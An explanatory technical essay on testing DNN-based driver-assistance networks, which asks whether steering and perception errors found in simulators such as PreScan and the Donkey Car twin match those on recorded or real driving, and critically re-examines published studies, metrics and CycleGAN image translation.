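# Whether failures found in simulation transfer to real-world driving data when testing DNN-based driver assistance

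## How driver-assistance networks are tested

A driver-assistance system steers, brakes or warns while a human driver remains responsible for the car. Many of these systems use deep neural networks (DNNs), which are layered functions fitted to example data, to turn camera images into steering commands or lists of detected objects. Engineers cannot establish that a DNN is safe by reading its code, so they test it on images from real roads and driving simulators, and by letting it drive a simulated or physical vehicle. The results do not always match. For example, a network may leave its lane in the simulator but stay in it on the road, or the reverse. Anyone who relies on simulated tests needs to know how often such mismatches happen and why.

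Real driving alone is not enough to show that a driver-assistance system is safe. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a system kills no more people than human drivers do. A change to the software can require new evidence. In a simulator, engineers can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like without endangering anyone. The drawback is the reality gap, which means any difference between a simulated test and its real counterpart.

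Research papers often use the terms "self-driving cars" or "autonomous driving systems" even when the network they describe only keeps a car in its lane, which driver-assistance systems also do.

### Two ways to build the system

In an end-to-end design, the network maps an image from the front camera directly to a steering angle, and sometimes to throttle and braking commands as well. In a modular design, the network handles only perception, for example by labelling every pixel of the image as road, vehicle or pavement. Separate software then plans a path and issues the commands.

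The choice between a modular system and an end-to-end network affects what a test can find out. Engineers can isolate part of a modular system. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) bypassed perception by giving the planning software the true positions of the obstacles, to see whether the failures went away. An end-to-end network has no such boundary between perception and planning. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) say they cannot cleanly separate the part of their network that extracts features from the part that steers.

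End-to-end networks are easy to score because their output is a single number that testers can compare with a human driver's. They are also easy to obtain. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, chose them because trained versions were public and other researchers already used them. Much of the direct evidence on transfer therefore concerns camera-based lane keeping, and is less relevant to other networks, such as one that detects pedestrians for emergency braking.

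### The Udacity recordings and the networks

Many of these studies rely on one set of driving recordings, which the online-education company Udacity released for a public challenge. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) describes the task as predicting, from a camera image, the steering angle that the human driver applied at that moment. The entry with the lowest root mean square error (RMSE) won. RMSE squares each error before averaging, so a few large errors raise it more than many small ones with the same total.

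Ul Haq and colleagues count 33,808 training images and 5,614 test images, recorded at 20 frames a second and each labelled with the human driver's steering. Du and colleagues count 101,397 training frames, about three times as many, because the car carried three cameras. The training drives last about 28 minutes in total and cover two-lane roads and divided highways, with strong sun, shadows and some traffic. The test images cover less than five minutes of driving, all in sunshine.

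The steering labels run from −1 (left) to +1 (right). *DeepTest* (2017), an early method for testing such networks, interprets these limits as 25° left and 25° right. Ul Haq and colleagues report finding no other explicit statement of the unit and use the same conversion, so all their figures in degrees depend on it.

Three networks from the challenge recur in the literature:

- Autumn first computes optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the picture between frames, and passes the result to a convolutional network, a DNN that scans an image with small filters. It uses only the lower half of the picture.
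- Chauffeur, which came third in the challenge, extracts features from each image with a convolutional network. A recurrent network, one that carries information along a sequence, then predicts the angle from the last 100 images.
- Komanda has a similar build, but its convolutional part works across time as well as space, and it uses the whole picture.

Bojarski and colleagues describe DAVE-2, a network from the chip maker NVIDIA. It has nine layers, five of them convolutional, and about 250,000 parameters. On a typical road test in New Jersey, it steered the car about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

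*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the first version of the study by Ul Haq and colleagues, tested Autumn and Chauffeur; the 2021 article added Komanda. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella repeated the first version in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023), also using networks called Autumn and Chauffeur. But their versions were plain convolutional networks with no recurrent part, newly trained on images from a small model car. Where the two studies disagree, the difference in networks may be part of the reason.

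### Where the images come from, and whether the output moves the car

Testers of a steering network choose the source of the images and the testing mode. The images may be recorded on a real road or generated by a simulator. In offline testing, the tester feeds the network a fixed set of labelled images and measures how far its outputs are from the labels. For recorded images, the label is the human driver's steering angle. For simulated images, Ul Haq and colleagues used PreScan, a commercial simulator used in the car industry, to compute the steering angle from the path of the road.

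In online testing, the network drives a simulated car. The simulator produces an image, the network returns a steering angle, and the simulator moves the car accordingly and produces the next image from the new position. This repeats until the run ends, so each steering angle affects the images that follow. The tester looks at what the car did, for instance whether it stayed in its lane. Stocco and colleagues point out that prediction error cannot be computed in this mode because the images generated during the run are unlabelled.

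| | Offline: the output changes nothing | Online: the output moves the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded images** | Autumn predicts the steering for Udacity's 5,614 test images | Bojarski and colleagues shift and rotate recorded video to follow DAVE-2's steering |
| **Simulated images** | Autumn predicts the steering for a fixed set of PreScan images | Autumn steers a simulated car in PreScan |

A network that drives a physical car is also under online test, but on live images, which belong in neither row.

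The top right cell differs from the others because a recording cannot respond to the network. Suppose a simulated car drifts to the edge of its lane and the network then steers it off the road. Replaying that failure on recorded data would require real images taken from the edge of that lane, at that angle, but the human driver never went there. The recording shows the view from the middle of the road regardless of the network's output.

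Bojarski and colleagues partly solved this problem by transforming each recorded frame to look roughly as it would from the position to which DAVE-2 had steered the virtual car. The transformation treats everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away, which distorts cars, poles, trees and buildings. Once the virtual car was more than a metre off centre, the program counted a human intervention and put the car back. The method can therefore show that a departure begins, but not how it would have continued. To check a closed-loop failure against reality, researchers have to search for recorded images that resemble the ones before the failure, or put the network in a real car.

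### Measuring an error and measuring a departure

The usual offline score is the mean absolute error (MAE). For *n* images with reference angles θ and predicted angles θ̂,

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\theta_i - \hat{\theta}_i\right|$$

On the Udacity test images, Ul Haq and colleagues measured an MAE of 0.034 for Autumn, 0.039 for Komanda and 0.055 for Chauffeur, or roughly 0.9° to 1.4°. Some error is acceptable because a car can safely tolerate small variations in steering, as *DeepTest* notes, and the human driver's own steering angle fluctuates even on a straight road.

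For online runs the basic quantity is the cross-track error (XTE), the sideways distance between the car and the centre of the track at a given moment. The tester places waypoints along the centre line. If *a* and *b* are the two waypoints nearest to a car at position *p*, then

$$\mathrm{XTE} = \frac{\left|(b_x-a_x)(p_y-a_y)-(b_y-a_y)(p_x-a_x)\right|}{\sqrt{(b_x-a_x)^2+(b_y-a_y)^2}}$$

Some studies keep the sign, to tell left from right. The maximum distance from centre of lane (MDCL) reduces a whole run to its worst moment. Ul Haq and colleagues cap it at 1.5 metres, by which point the car has left its lane, and scale it to lie between 0 and 1. With *d* for the sideways distance from the lane centre at each time step *j*,

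$$\mathrm{MDCL} = \frac{\min\left(\max_j |d_j|,\ 1.5\ \mathrm{m}\right)}{1.5\ \mathrm{m}}$$

XTE is measured from the centre of the track and MDCL from the centre of one lane. This difference disappears on a track where the car follows the middle line, and Stocco and colleagues treat the largest XTE of a run as the counterpart of MDCL.

In an invented example, four images have the labels 0, 0, 0.10 and 0.10, and the network predicts 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06. The errors are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.04, so the MAE is 0.04, or 1°. The same network then drives the same road. At one moment, the nearest waypoints are at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and the car is at (6, 0.6), in metres, so the XTE is 0.6 metres. Later, the car reaches its greatest distance from the centre, 1.2 metres, so the MDCL is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8.

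Whether that network passes depends on the thresholds. Ul Haq and colleagues accept an MAE below 0.1 (2.5°) and an MDCL below 0.7 (about one metre), so the invented network passes offline testing but fails online. They often found this kind of disagreement. Stocco and colleagues give the 0.7 as roughly 1.5 metres, but the scaling gives 1.05 metres.

The two limits are meant to match. Ul Haq and colleagues assumed that a car travels at 30 km/h for 2.7 seconds, and calculated the steering error that would move it one metre sideways. Their answer of 2.5° fits a car travelling in a straight line at that angle to the road, which would cover 22.5 metres and end up just under one metre to the side. A car that held its front wheels 2.5° off would follow a curve and end up further to the side, so the offline limit is lenient.

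### The Donkey Car

Few university groups can afford to crash full-size cars, and several studies that compare simulation with physical driving instead use the Donkey Car, an open-source kit that turns a remote-controlled model car into one that a neural network can drive. The parts cost about $250 to $300, according to Donkeycar's *About Donkey®*, and the software includes a simulator. A team can therefore run the same test on the physical car and on its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track.

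Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran a one-sixteenth-scale car at up to 5 km/h on a track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. They built the virtual track from a photograph of the real one and matched the virtual camera to the real camera in height, field of view and frame rate. A car counts as off the road when it strays more than half the track's width, about 26 centimetres, from the centre.

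The simulator gives the exact cross-track error (XTE), which is the car's distance from its intended path, but the physical car has no instrument to measure it. One team trained a second network to estimate XTE from the car's camera images, with an average error of 2.34 centimetres. In their 2025 experiments, Lambertenghi and colleagues instead used a motion-capture system that tracks markers on the car with sub-millimetre accuracy. They also added a depth sensor so that they could test a modular system alongside an end-to-end one.

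These small-scale experiments use real light, a real camera and a real motor, on a track where every run can be repeated. The *Mind the Gap!* track had no traffic and a single fixed layout. According to the 2026 mapping, physical driving at this scale does not by itself establish that a result also holds for a full-size car.

### What it means for a result to transfer

Researchers say that simulation results "transfer" and may mean any of four things.

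The claim that simulation results transfer to the real world may mean that a network makes similar prediction errors on simulated and recorded images of comparable roads. This is an offline claim, and MAE is enough to check it. The claim may also mean that the car drives in a similar way in both settings, which testers can check by comparing the XTE values of the runs or the shapes of the paths. To compare paths, the 2025 study uses the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other, with neither ever turning back.

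The claim may instead be that each test condition produces the same result, pass or fail, in simulation and in reality. Or it may be only that whichever network fails less often in the simulator also fails less often on the road.

Simulated and real-world tests can agree in one respect and differ in another. A car that strays 20 centimetres from the lane centre in simulation and 80 on the road can pass both tests despite driving quite differently. If one network fails 10% of its tests in simulation and 20% of the same tests on the road, and another fails 30% and 40%, the simulated results rank the two correctly, but at least 10% of the verdicts on each network must be wrong. A correct ranking could be enough for a developer choosing between the two networks, but not for one deciding whether a particular network may go on the road.

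Simulated test results can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a test that fails in simulation but passes in reality, which leads engineers to investigate a defect that exists only in the simulator. A test that passes in simulation but fails in reality creates false confidence, which is more dangerous because the defect stays in the car.

The measured transfer rate also depends on whether it is calculated as a share of simulated failures or of real ones. Suppose a network is tested under 100 conditions and fails 40 in both simulation and reality, 10 only in simulation, 20 only in reality and 30 in neither. Then 80% of the simulated failures (40 of 50) also occur in reality, while simulation exposes 67% of the real failures (40 of 60). An engineer can use the first figure to judge how far to trust a failure found in simulation, and the second to judge how far to trust a simulation that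 finds none.

Some papers call these errors false positives and false negatives. Stocco and colleagues (2023) use the terms to compare offline and online testing, where a false negative is a run in which the car left the road although the prediction error had stayed acceptable. Both kinds of testing can take place in one simulator, so a false negative in this sense need not involve real-world driving.

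## Whether networks make the same errors on simulated and recorded images

Offline transfer is the easiest kind to check because it only requires comparing prediction errors. Ul Haq and colleagues made this comparison because the rest of their study depended on it. The networks they tested, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, had been trained on real images, but the team could only test their driving in the PreScan simulator. If the networks processed PreScan's images incorrectly, a simulated car might leave its lane more because of the simulator than because of a flaw in the network. The first version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, had already treated the comparison as a prerequisite. Both versions conclude that simulated data can substitute for real data, but their numbers support a weaker conclusion.

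### Matching PreScan scenes to the Udacity video

Ul Haq and colleagues first defined a test scene by 32 attributes of the road, the vehicle, the weather and the surroundings, such as the type of road, the car's speed and the presence of buildings. They took the attributes partly from the Udacity video and partly from PreScan's settings. Rules exclude combinations that break traffic law or physics. For example, the car may not exceed 20 km/h on a steep curved road. Each scene is a list of 32 values, from which PreScan produces a sequence of images.

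The team saw no way to extract these values automatically from the Udacity video, so they looked through the test images themselves, noted which values occurred, and dropped all the others. For example, they kept only sunny weather because the test video is sunny. They then generated 100 random scenes from the remaining values.

A random sunny road is not yet a copy of any particular stretch of the video. Nor could the team simply order PreScan to produce a given series of steering angles, because the steering angle is not one of its settings. So for each simulated sequence they searched the video for the stretch on which the human driver had steered most similarly. Let the simulated sequence have *n* images with reference angles θˢ, and let θʳ be the reference angles of the video. The best starting point is

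$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\theta^{s}_{j}-\theta^{r}_{x+j}\right|$$

In other words, they slid the simulated sequence along the video frame by frame and kept the position where the two sets of angles differed least. They accepted the pair as comparable if the average difference at that position was at most 0.1, or 2.5°:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\theta^{s}_{j}-\theta^{r}_{x^{*}+j}\right| \le 0.1$$

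The team set the limit at 0.1 after preliminary trials, and 92 of the 100 scenes had a match. A much stricter limit would have left many scenes unmatched, and a much looser one would have paired roads that bend differently.

In one pair of simulated and recorded sequences, the reference angles are identical at the 40th frame, and both images show a similar road with oncoming traffic. At the 112th frame the angles differ by 0.1115, nearly 2.8°, and the buildings and trees have different shapes. The human driver's steering also fluctuates throughout, while PreScan's computed angle changes smoothly. The researchers did not try to match colours, because converting the Udacity images to a single colour had changed the networks' predictions by no more than 0.006° on average.

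### What the three networks did

For each pair, Ul Haq and colleagues calculated a network's MAE on the simulated images and on the recorded ones. They called the results consistent if the two MAEs differed by no more than 0.1.

| Network | MAE on all Udacity test images | Mean difference in MAE within a pair | Pairs differing by no more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.034 | 0.027 | 95.6% (88 of 92) |
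| Komanda | 0.039 | 0.023 | 96.7% (89 of 92) |
| Chauffeur | 0.055 | 0.080 | 66.3% (61 of 92) |

Unlike the other networks, Chauffeur had a larger error on the simulated images in all 31 of its inconsistent pairs, so a tester who relied on PreScan would mostly get false alarms about Chauffeur. On several simulated sequences, Chauffeur's error exceeded 0.2, or 5°, while the errors of Autumn and Komanda on the same images stayed below 0.1, so the images were not unreadable in general.

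Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that Chauffeur overfitted to the texture of real images and so depended on details that PreScan does not reproduce. They say Autumn avoided this because it works from optical flow instead of the raw image. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Komanda does not preprocess images this way, yet its errors changed least. The researchers did not retrain Chauffeur or alter the textures to test their explanation.

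The authors conclude that simulated data is a reliable alternative to real data, since the mean difference is below 0.1 for all three networks. They expect Chauffeur's false alarms to be manageable but warn that a worse simulator could produce many more, so the finding is limited to PreScan.

### How much a tolerance of 0.1 allows

The conclusion depends on allowing a difference of 0.1, which is generous because it is two to three times the error these networks ordinarily make on real images. Autumn's MAE could almost quadruple, from 0.034 to 0.134, and the pair would still count as consistent. The mean differences look much less reassuring relative to each network's ordinary error, at about 80% of it for Autumn, 60% for Komanda and 145% for Chauffeur.

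Ul Haq and colleagues also use this figure as the limit for failing a network in offline testing, so a "consistent" pair can include one pass and one fail. For example, a network with an MAE of 0.05 on the recorded images and 0.12 on the simulated ones would pass on the first set and fail on the second, even though the difference is only 0.07. Ul Haq and colleagues do not report how many of the 92 pairs changed verdict in this way, which is what a tester would most want to know.

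A less obvious problem comes from using 0.1 twice, once to match the sequences and once to compare the errors. Imagine a useless network that outputs the same angle *c* whatever the image shows. Write θˢ and θʳ for the reference angles in a matched pair. By the triangle inequality,

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|\theta^{s}_{j}-c|-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|\theta^{r}_{j}-c|\right| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\theta^{s}_{j}-\theta^{r}_{j}\right| \le 0.1$$

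The left-hand side is the difference between the network's two errors, and the last step is the matching rule. The useless network would be consistent on all 92 pairs and outscore Autumn, Komanda and Chauffeur. The test can still detect a network that does far worse on simulated images, as it did with Chauffeur. But a score of 96% is poor evidence that a network responds the same way to simulated and real roads.

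The matching of simulated to recorded images is also imprecise. According to Ul Haq and colleagues, steering angles above 3° in the Udacity data indicate real curves, and smaller ones are mostly the driver's ordinary corrections on a straight road. An average tolerance of 2.5° is therefore barely fine enough to tell a straight road from a gentle bend. Roads that need the same steering can also look very different. Stocco and colleagues point to a pair in the first version of the study in which the real image has a double solid yellow line on the left and a solid white line on the right. The simulated image has a broken white line on the left, and a shadow hides the line on the right. Lane markings are presumably among the most useful features in the image for a lane-keeping network.

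Stocco and colleagues also write that the matching used the networks' predicted angles. The formula in the 2021 article uses the reference angles, but the complaint about appearance holds in either case. Loose matching could have made simulation look either better or worse than it is. When the two images in a pair show different roads, some of the difference in error comes from the roads rather than the rendering, so a proper match might have brought the errors closer together.

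In 31 of the 92 sunny scenes, Chauffeur's simulated error exceeded its real error by more than 0.1, so its simulated error was above 0.1 in at least 34% of them. In their next experiment, Ul Haq and colleagues added rain, snow and fog, which ought to make steering harder, but Chauffeur's offline error reached 0.1 in only 15 of 90 scenes, or 17%. The drop, which they do not comment on, suggests that the measured gap depends a good deal on which scenes the random generator produces.

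### The re-analysis of 31 pairs

Stocco and colleagues reanalysed the original data, using the published materials to recover the predictions, reference angles and errors for 31 of the 92 sequences. Because an MAE reduces a whole sequence to one number, they compared the errors on individual images instead. They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be larger than those in another, and Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two means in standard deviations. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 or more is a large effect.

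For Autumn, the errors on simulated and recorded images differed significantly, and with a large effect, in 30 of the 31 pairs. The article's text mistakenly reports a large effect for 24 of the 31 Chauffeur pairs ("84%"), but its table shows only 13 (42%). The 24 includes all significant differences: 3 negligible, 5 small, 3 medium and 13 large. The percentage is also wrong, since 24 of 31 is 77%; elsewhere in the article, 84% is the share of Chauffeur's pairs within the tolerance of 0.1. Across both networks, 43 of the 62 comparisons show a large effect.

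In the re-analysis by Stocco and colleagues, Autumn looks worse than Chauffeur on both measures, which is the opposite of the 2021 result. The mean difference is 0.08 for Autumn and 0.06 for Chauffeur, with 74% and 84% of pairs within the tolerance. These figures do not fit the earlier ones. If 74% of 31 pairs are within the tolerance, eight Autumn pairs are outside it, but Ul Haq and colleagues found only four such pairs among all 92. The two articles cannot be describing the same Autumn data. Until someone reconciles them, we have little basis for saying which of these two networks performs better with PreScan.

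The main finding of the re-analysis is easier to accept, and it does not contradict the small differences in MAE. Suppose a network's errors average 0.03 on recorded images and 0.05 on simulated ones, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each case. Then *d* is 2, which is very large, although the average errors differ by only half a degree. The original study established that the gap is usually small compared with 2.5°, and the re-analysis established that it is often large compared with the normal variation in a network's errors. The first result is enough for judging whether a network still roughly works on PreScan images, but the second makes it risky to treat a particular simulated error as though it had happened on the road.

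The significance tests deserve less weight than the effect sizes. The Mann–Whitney test assumes independent observations, but video frames taken a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical. A sequence of several hundred frames therefore contains much less information than its length suggests, and the test will produce significant results too easily. Stocco and colleagues later replaced the loosely matched pairs with translated copies of the same images, which made the errors more similar in most cases.

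### Cloning a real scene

To fix loose matching, researchers can rebuild a specific real scene in the simulator and run the same network on both versions. Those who study perception networks have done this for a decade. The method suits their work because a detector outputs a list of objects, and each object in a cloned scene has a known counterpart in the real one.

*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (Lim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compares several simulated datasets by how much they copy from real ones. nuCarla copies only the sensor layout and file format of nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. DIVA-Sim rebuilds the road network of nuScenes clips and replays the recorded movements of the traffic. Virtual KITTI (2016) also reproduces the buildings and trees around the road in KITTI, another well-known set of recordings. In its successor, Virtual KITTI 2, the virtual camera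 follows the path of the real one frame by frame, so a researcher can compare a network's output on any recorded frame with its output on the matching simulated frame.

In their 2026 mapping of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues count 105 that concern perception. Of these, 56 deal only with cameras and 23 only with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances and returns a cloud of points. Across all topics, 132 studies make some direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. Only eight use Virtual KITTI.

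Lim and colleagues provide a recent camera example on a large scale. They rebuilt recorded drives from Sangam and Pangyo, two urban districts in South Korea, in a simulator that already contained the districts' roads and buildings. The procedure has three steps:

1. They placed each drive on the virtual map by means of the car's satellite positioning trace, and discarded any drive that left the mapped area.
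2. They replaced every recorded car, bus and truck with a model from the simulator's library. They ranked the models by how closely their length, width and height fitted the real vehicle, and chose among the best five by appearance.
3. They estimated where the sensors sat on the recording car, by adjusting the virtual LiDAR's position until the simulated vehicles lined up with the recorded ones.

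This produced 168 paired clips with about 30,000 frames. The clips in each pair match far more closely than steering angles would allow, because the recordings included precise positions and a labelled box around each vehicle.

The usual score for a 3D object detector is mean average precision (mAP), which rises when the detector finds more of the labelled objects and reports fewer that are not there. Lim and colleagues used their pairs to train an image generator that turns renderings into realistic images, then trained detectors on its output. One of these, DETR3D, reached 93.18% of the mAP it achieved when trained on real images from the target region. This result measures how useful the generated images are for training, not whether an already trained detector makes the same errors on a recording and on its clone.

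The results for the steering networks do not settle that question because the two tasks differ. A steering network outputs one number, and on a straight road a number near zero is almost always right. A 3D detector has to find each vehicle and estimate its position, size and direction, so an unfamiliar image can cause many more kinds of error. The clone also has flaws unrelated to rendering quality. Each library model is only the nearest available substitute for the real vehicle, and Lim and colleagues had to correct some misalignment caused by differences in vehicle size and ground height. Any loss of mAP on the clone would combine the effects of these flaws with those of rendering quality.

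Comparing two mAP scores also would not establish whether a detector misses the same objects in both settings. In a hypothetical scene with 100 vehicles, a detector might miss 20 in the recording and 50 in the clone. If all 20 real misses are among the 50 simulated ones, 40% of the simulated failures are real. With the same totals but no overlap, none of the simulated failures occur in the recording, and the simulation reveals none of the real ones. Average scores discard the information needed to distinguish these cases, but a cloned scene allows detections to be compared vehicle by vehicle, which is its main advantage over a loosely matched scene.

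### Differences that cloning leaves in place

LiDAR comparisons follow the same logic. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (Huch et al., 2023) compared real and simulated scans while controlling the scenario and traffic movements. This leaves the sensor and the virtual surroundings, rather than the traffic, as possible explanations for any difference.

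A digital twin can differ from its site in basic ways. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) examines twins of two sites where fixed LiDAR scanners monitor the road. The twins contained no walking pedestrians. Their frames held about 220,000 points each, compared with 50,000 in the real test frames, which had been cropped. Simulated objects were smaller than real ones, had fewer points on them and were labelled with tighter boxes. One twin was also misaligned with the real sensor's coordinates.

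The detector in that work was trained on the twin and tested on real scans, so its scores do not show whether one fixed detector makes the same errors on both. Some of the listed differences would still produce false alarms or distorted scores. The missing pedestrians would produce false confidence, since no test on such a twin can show that a detector overlooks people on foot. A tighter box in the labels changes the score even if the detector's output is exactly the same, so part of a measured gap can come from how the boxes were drawn.

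Even if the clone is good and the network gives the same output on both versions, it may have reached that output in different ways. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, give the example of a steering network that relies on lane boundaries in the real image and on an irrelevant feature of the sky in the synthetic one. The steering angles match only by luck, and may not match in the next scene.

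To look for such cases, they paired KITTI frames with synthetic counterparts and ran three fixed networks on both: one that predicts the steering angle, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks lane lines. For each image they searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would noticeably alter the output. For the steering network, the target was a shift of 0.1 in its prediction, and a change counted once it had achieved at least 80% of that. The places where the pixels had to change form a map *M* of what the output depends on. They averaged each map over a coarse grid of *h* × *w* cells and measured the distance between the real map and the synthetic one:

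$$D = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{p=1}^{hw}\left(\tilde{M}_{\mathrm{real}}(p)-\tilde{M}_{\mathrm{synthetic}}(p)\right)^{2}$$

A second version of the measure groups the map by what is in the picture, such as road or sky, to indicate which gained or lost influence.

Image generators that scored well on output agreement did not reliably score well on *D*, so similar outputs do not necessarily mean similar reasons. For all three networks, Safaei and colleagues found that agreement in output and similarity in appearance each had at most a weak and inconsistent rank correlation with the distance between the maps. They also built a control case in which they knew the network was relying on different evidence, and their measure detected the difference when a comparison of outputs did not.

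The result may not hold for plain renderings, because the synthetic images came from ten generative models, not directly from a simulator. The paper acknowledges that the search for the smallest change is noisy and sensitive to its settings, so some of the distance between two maps may be noise. Using the measure to guide the training of the generators brought no advantage, and the paper offers it as a diagnostic aid, not a certificate of safety. Even so, the control case shows that a network can give matching outputs on a matched pair of images while responding to different things in each.

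## Whether more realistic images make simulated failures more credible

When a network steers a simulated car out of its lane, the cause may be the simulator's artificial-looking images. One remedy is image translation, which uses a generative model to make simulated images look more real before the network receives them. It can also make real images look simulated. Researchers have shown that translation can reduce the difference between a network's errors on simulated and real images. They have much less evidence that a failure on translated images would also happen on a road.

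### How CycleGAN learns from unpaired images

It would be simplest to train a translator on pairs, each with a simulated image and a photograph of exactly the same scene, but such pairs are scarce. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which doesn't need them. A tester can supply a folder of simulator images and a folder of road photographs without matching one to the other.

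CycleGAN trains four networks together. One generator, *G*, turns a simulated image *x* into a realistic one, and a second generator, *F*, turns a real image *y* into a simulated-looking one. Each generator has a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that an image is a genuine member of the target collection. For *G* and its discriminator *D*, the adversarial loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\log D(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log\left(1-D(G(x))\right)\right]$$

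where 𝔼 means the average over a collection. Training adjusts *D* to raise this quantity and *G* to lower it, so the translated images become harder to tell from real ones. In practice Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable.

This loss rewards realistic output but does not tie it to the input. *G* could turn a simulated straight road into a convincing photograph of a left-hand bend. CycleGAN therefore translates every result back again and penalises any difference from the starting image, pixel by pixel:

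$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left\|F(G(x))-x\right\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\left\|G(F(y))-y\right\|_1$$

This is the cycle-consistency loss. The full objective adds the adversarial losses for both directions to ten times the cycle-consistency loss.

### When the label no longer fits the image

A translation preserves the label if the original label is still correct for the new image. If the translation moves a lane line or erases an obstacle, the label may no longer fit, and the tester may mistake a correct output for an error or vice versa.

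Cycle consistency does not rule this out. Suppose both collections show an empty track with as many left bends as right bends, and *G* turns each scene into a perfect but mirrored photograph. *F* mirrors it back, so the cycle-consistency loss is zero. The discriminator cannot distinguish the mirrored photographs from real ones, because mirrored bends are as common as the originals. But the steering label for every bend now has the wrong sign.

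In a milder case reported by Zhu and colleagues, CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings when turning street photographs into maps of labelled regions. They suggest that some labelled data may be needed to prevent this. CycleGAN also garbled a picture of a man on a horse when turning horses into zebras, because the training images contained no riders. An image translator trained on empty roads could distort an unexpected obstacle in the same way. Usefully for testers, CycleGAN mostly changes colour and texture, and Zhu and colleagues had little success getting it to change shapes.

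To measure how much of the intended content survived, they used CycleGAN to generate street photographs from label maps and ran a standard segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, on the results. The network recovered the intended class for 52% of pixels, compared with 71% for pix2pix, an earlier translator trained on matched pairs. CycleGAN still scored 51% without the cycle-consistency loss, so the loss did little to preserve content on this measure. It helped more when translating photographs into label maps, where training without it tended to produce the same label map whatever the photograph showed.

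### The 31 translated drives

Stocco and colleagues replaced the original study's loosely matched pairs with closer ones. They collected 7,906 real images with human steering labels by driving the Donkey Car by hand on 31 short drives, then used CycleGAN to translate each image into the style of the Donkey Car simulator. They ran Autumn and Chauffeur offline on both versions and compared the errors. They had trained one copy of each network on real images and another on simulated ones.

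For the networks trained on real images, the article reports "negligible differences" in 55% of drives for Autumn and 77% for Chauffeur. According to its table, these are the shares of drives in which the Mann–Whitney test found no significant difference. The shares with a negligible effect size are 39% for Autumn and 94% for Chauffeur.

| Network | Training images | MAE difference below 0.1 | No significant difference | Negligible effect size |
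|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Real | 39% | 55% | 39% |
| Chauffeur | Real | 90% | 77% | 94% |
| Autumn | Simulated | 68% | 84% | 71% |
| Chauffeur | Simulated | 100% | 68% | 87% |

Finding no significant difference is only weak evidence that the errors are the same. By the usual standard, a test has enough statistical power if it would detect a real difference at least 80% of the time. None of Chauffeur's 24 non-significant drives reached that level, while 13 of Autumn's 17 did. Stocco and colleagues point out that confirming very small effects would take a huge number of images.

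Translation made the errors more alike in relative terms. In the re-analysis of the original pairs, 30 of Autumn's 31 comparisons had a large effect size. After translation, all 31 effect sizes were negligible or small. But the share of Autumn's drives within the 0.1 tolerance fell from 74% to 39%.

Both results can be true because Cohen's *d* divides the difference in mean error by the standard deviation. If the means differ by more than 0.1 and *d* is still below 0.5, the upper limit of a small effect, the standard deviation must be above 0.2. Autumn's errors on those drives varied so much that a difference larger than the tolerance counted as a small effect. A tester who needs the simulated error to be close to the real one therefore can't rely on a small effect size.

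The article's average differences are also misleading. For the copy of Autumn trained on simulated images, the average is 0.01, but about ten of the 31 drives differed by more than 0.1. Those ten alone would make the average size of the difference at least 0.03. Positive and negative differences presumably cancelled out.

A more basic problem is that the "simulated" images began as photographs. They kept the real camera position, track and steering label, so they left out any mistakes in the simulator's model of the scene. They may also have kept hidden traces of the photographs. Zhu and colleagues found that CycleGAN could turn an aerial photograph into a map and back again with most of the detail intact, even though a map normally contains much less information. The translated map must have contained some of the detail that a normal map leaves out. If the translated Donkey Car images did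 the same, they would be easier for a network trained on photographs than genuine simulator images are.

The experiment therefore gives a favourable estimate of how well networks handle a simulator's visual style. The test was offline, so it includes no driving failures.

### Which image scores track a network's errors

Computer vision offers many scores that could help a tester choose between translators, which make simulator images more realistic, without testing every network on each translator's output. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the distribution of features in two collections of images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two individual images, giving more weight to their structure than to exact pixel values.

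In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving Testing*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) examined 13 image quality metrics. They translated images with pix2pix and CycleGAN for vehicle detection and end-to-end lane keeping, using paired simulated and real datasets. They then measured how strongly each metric correlated with changes in the detection and lane-keeping networks' prediction errors, their confidence, and the parts of the image they responded to.

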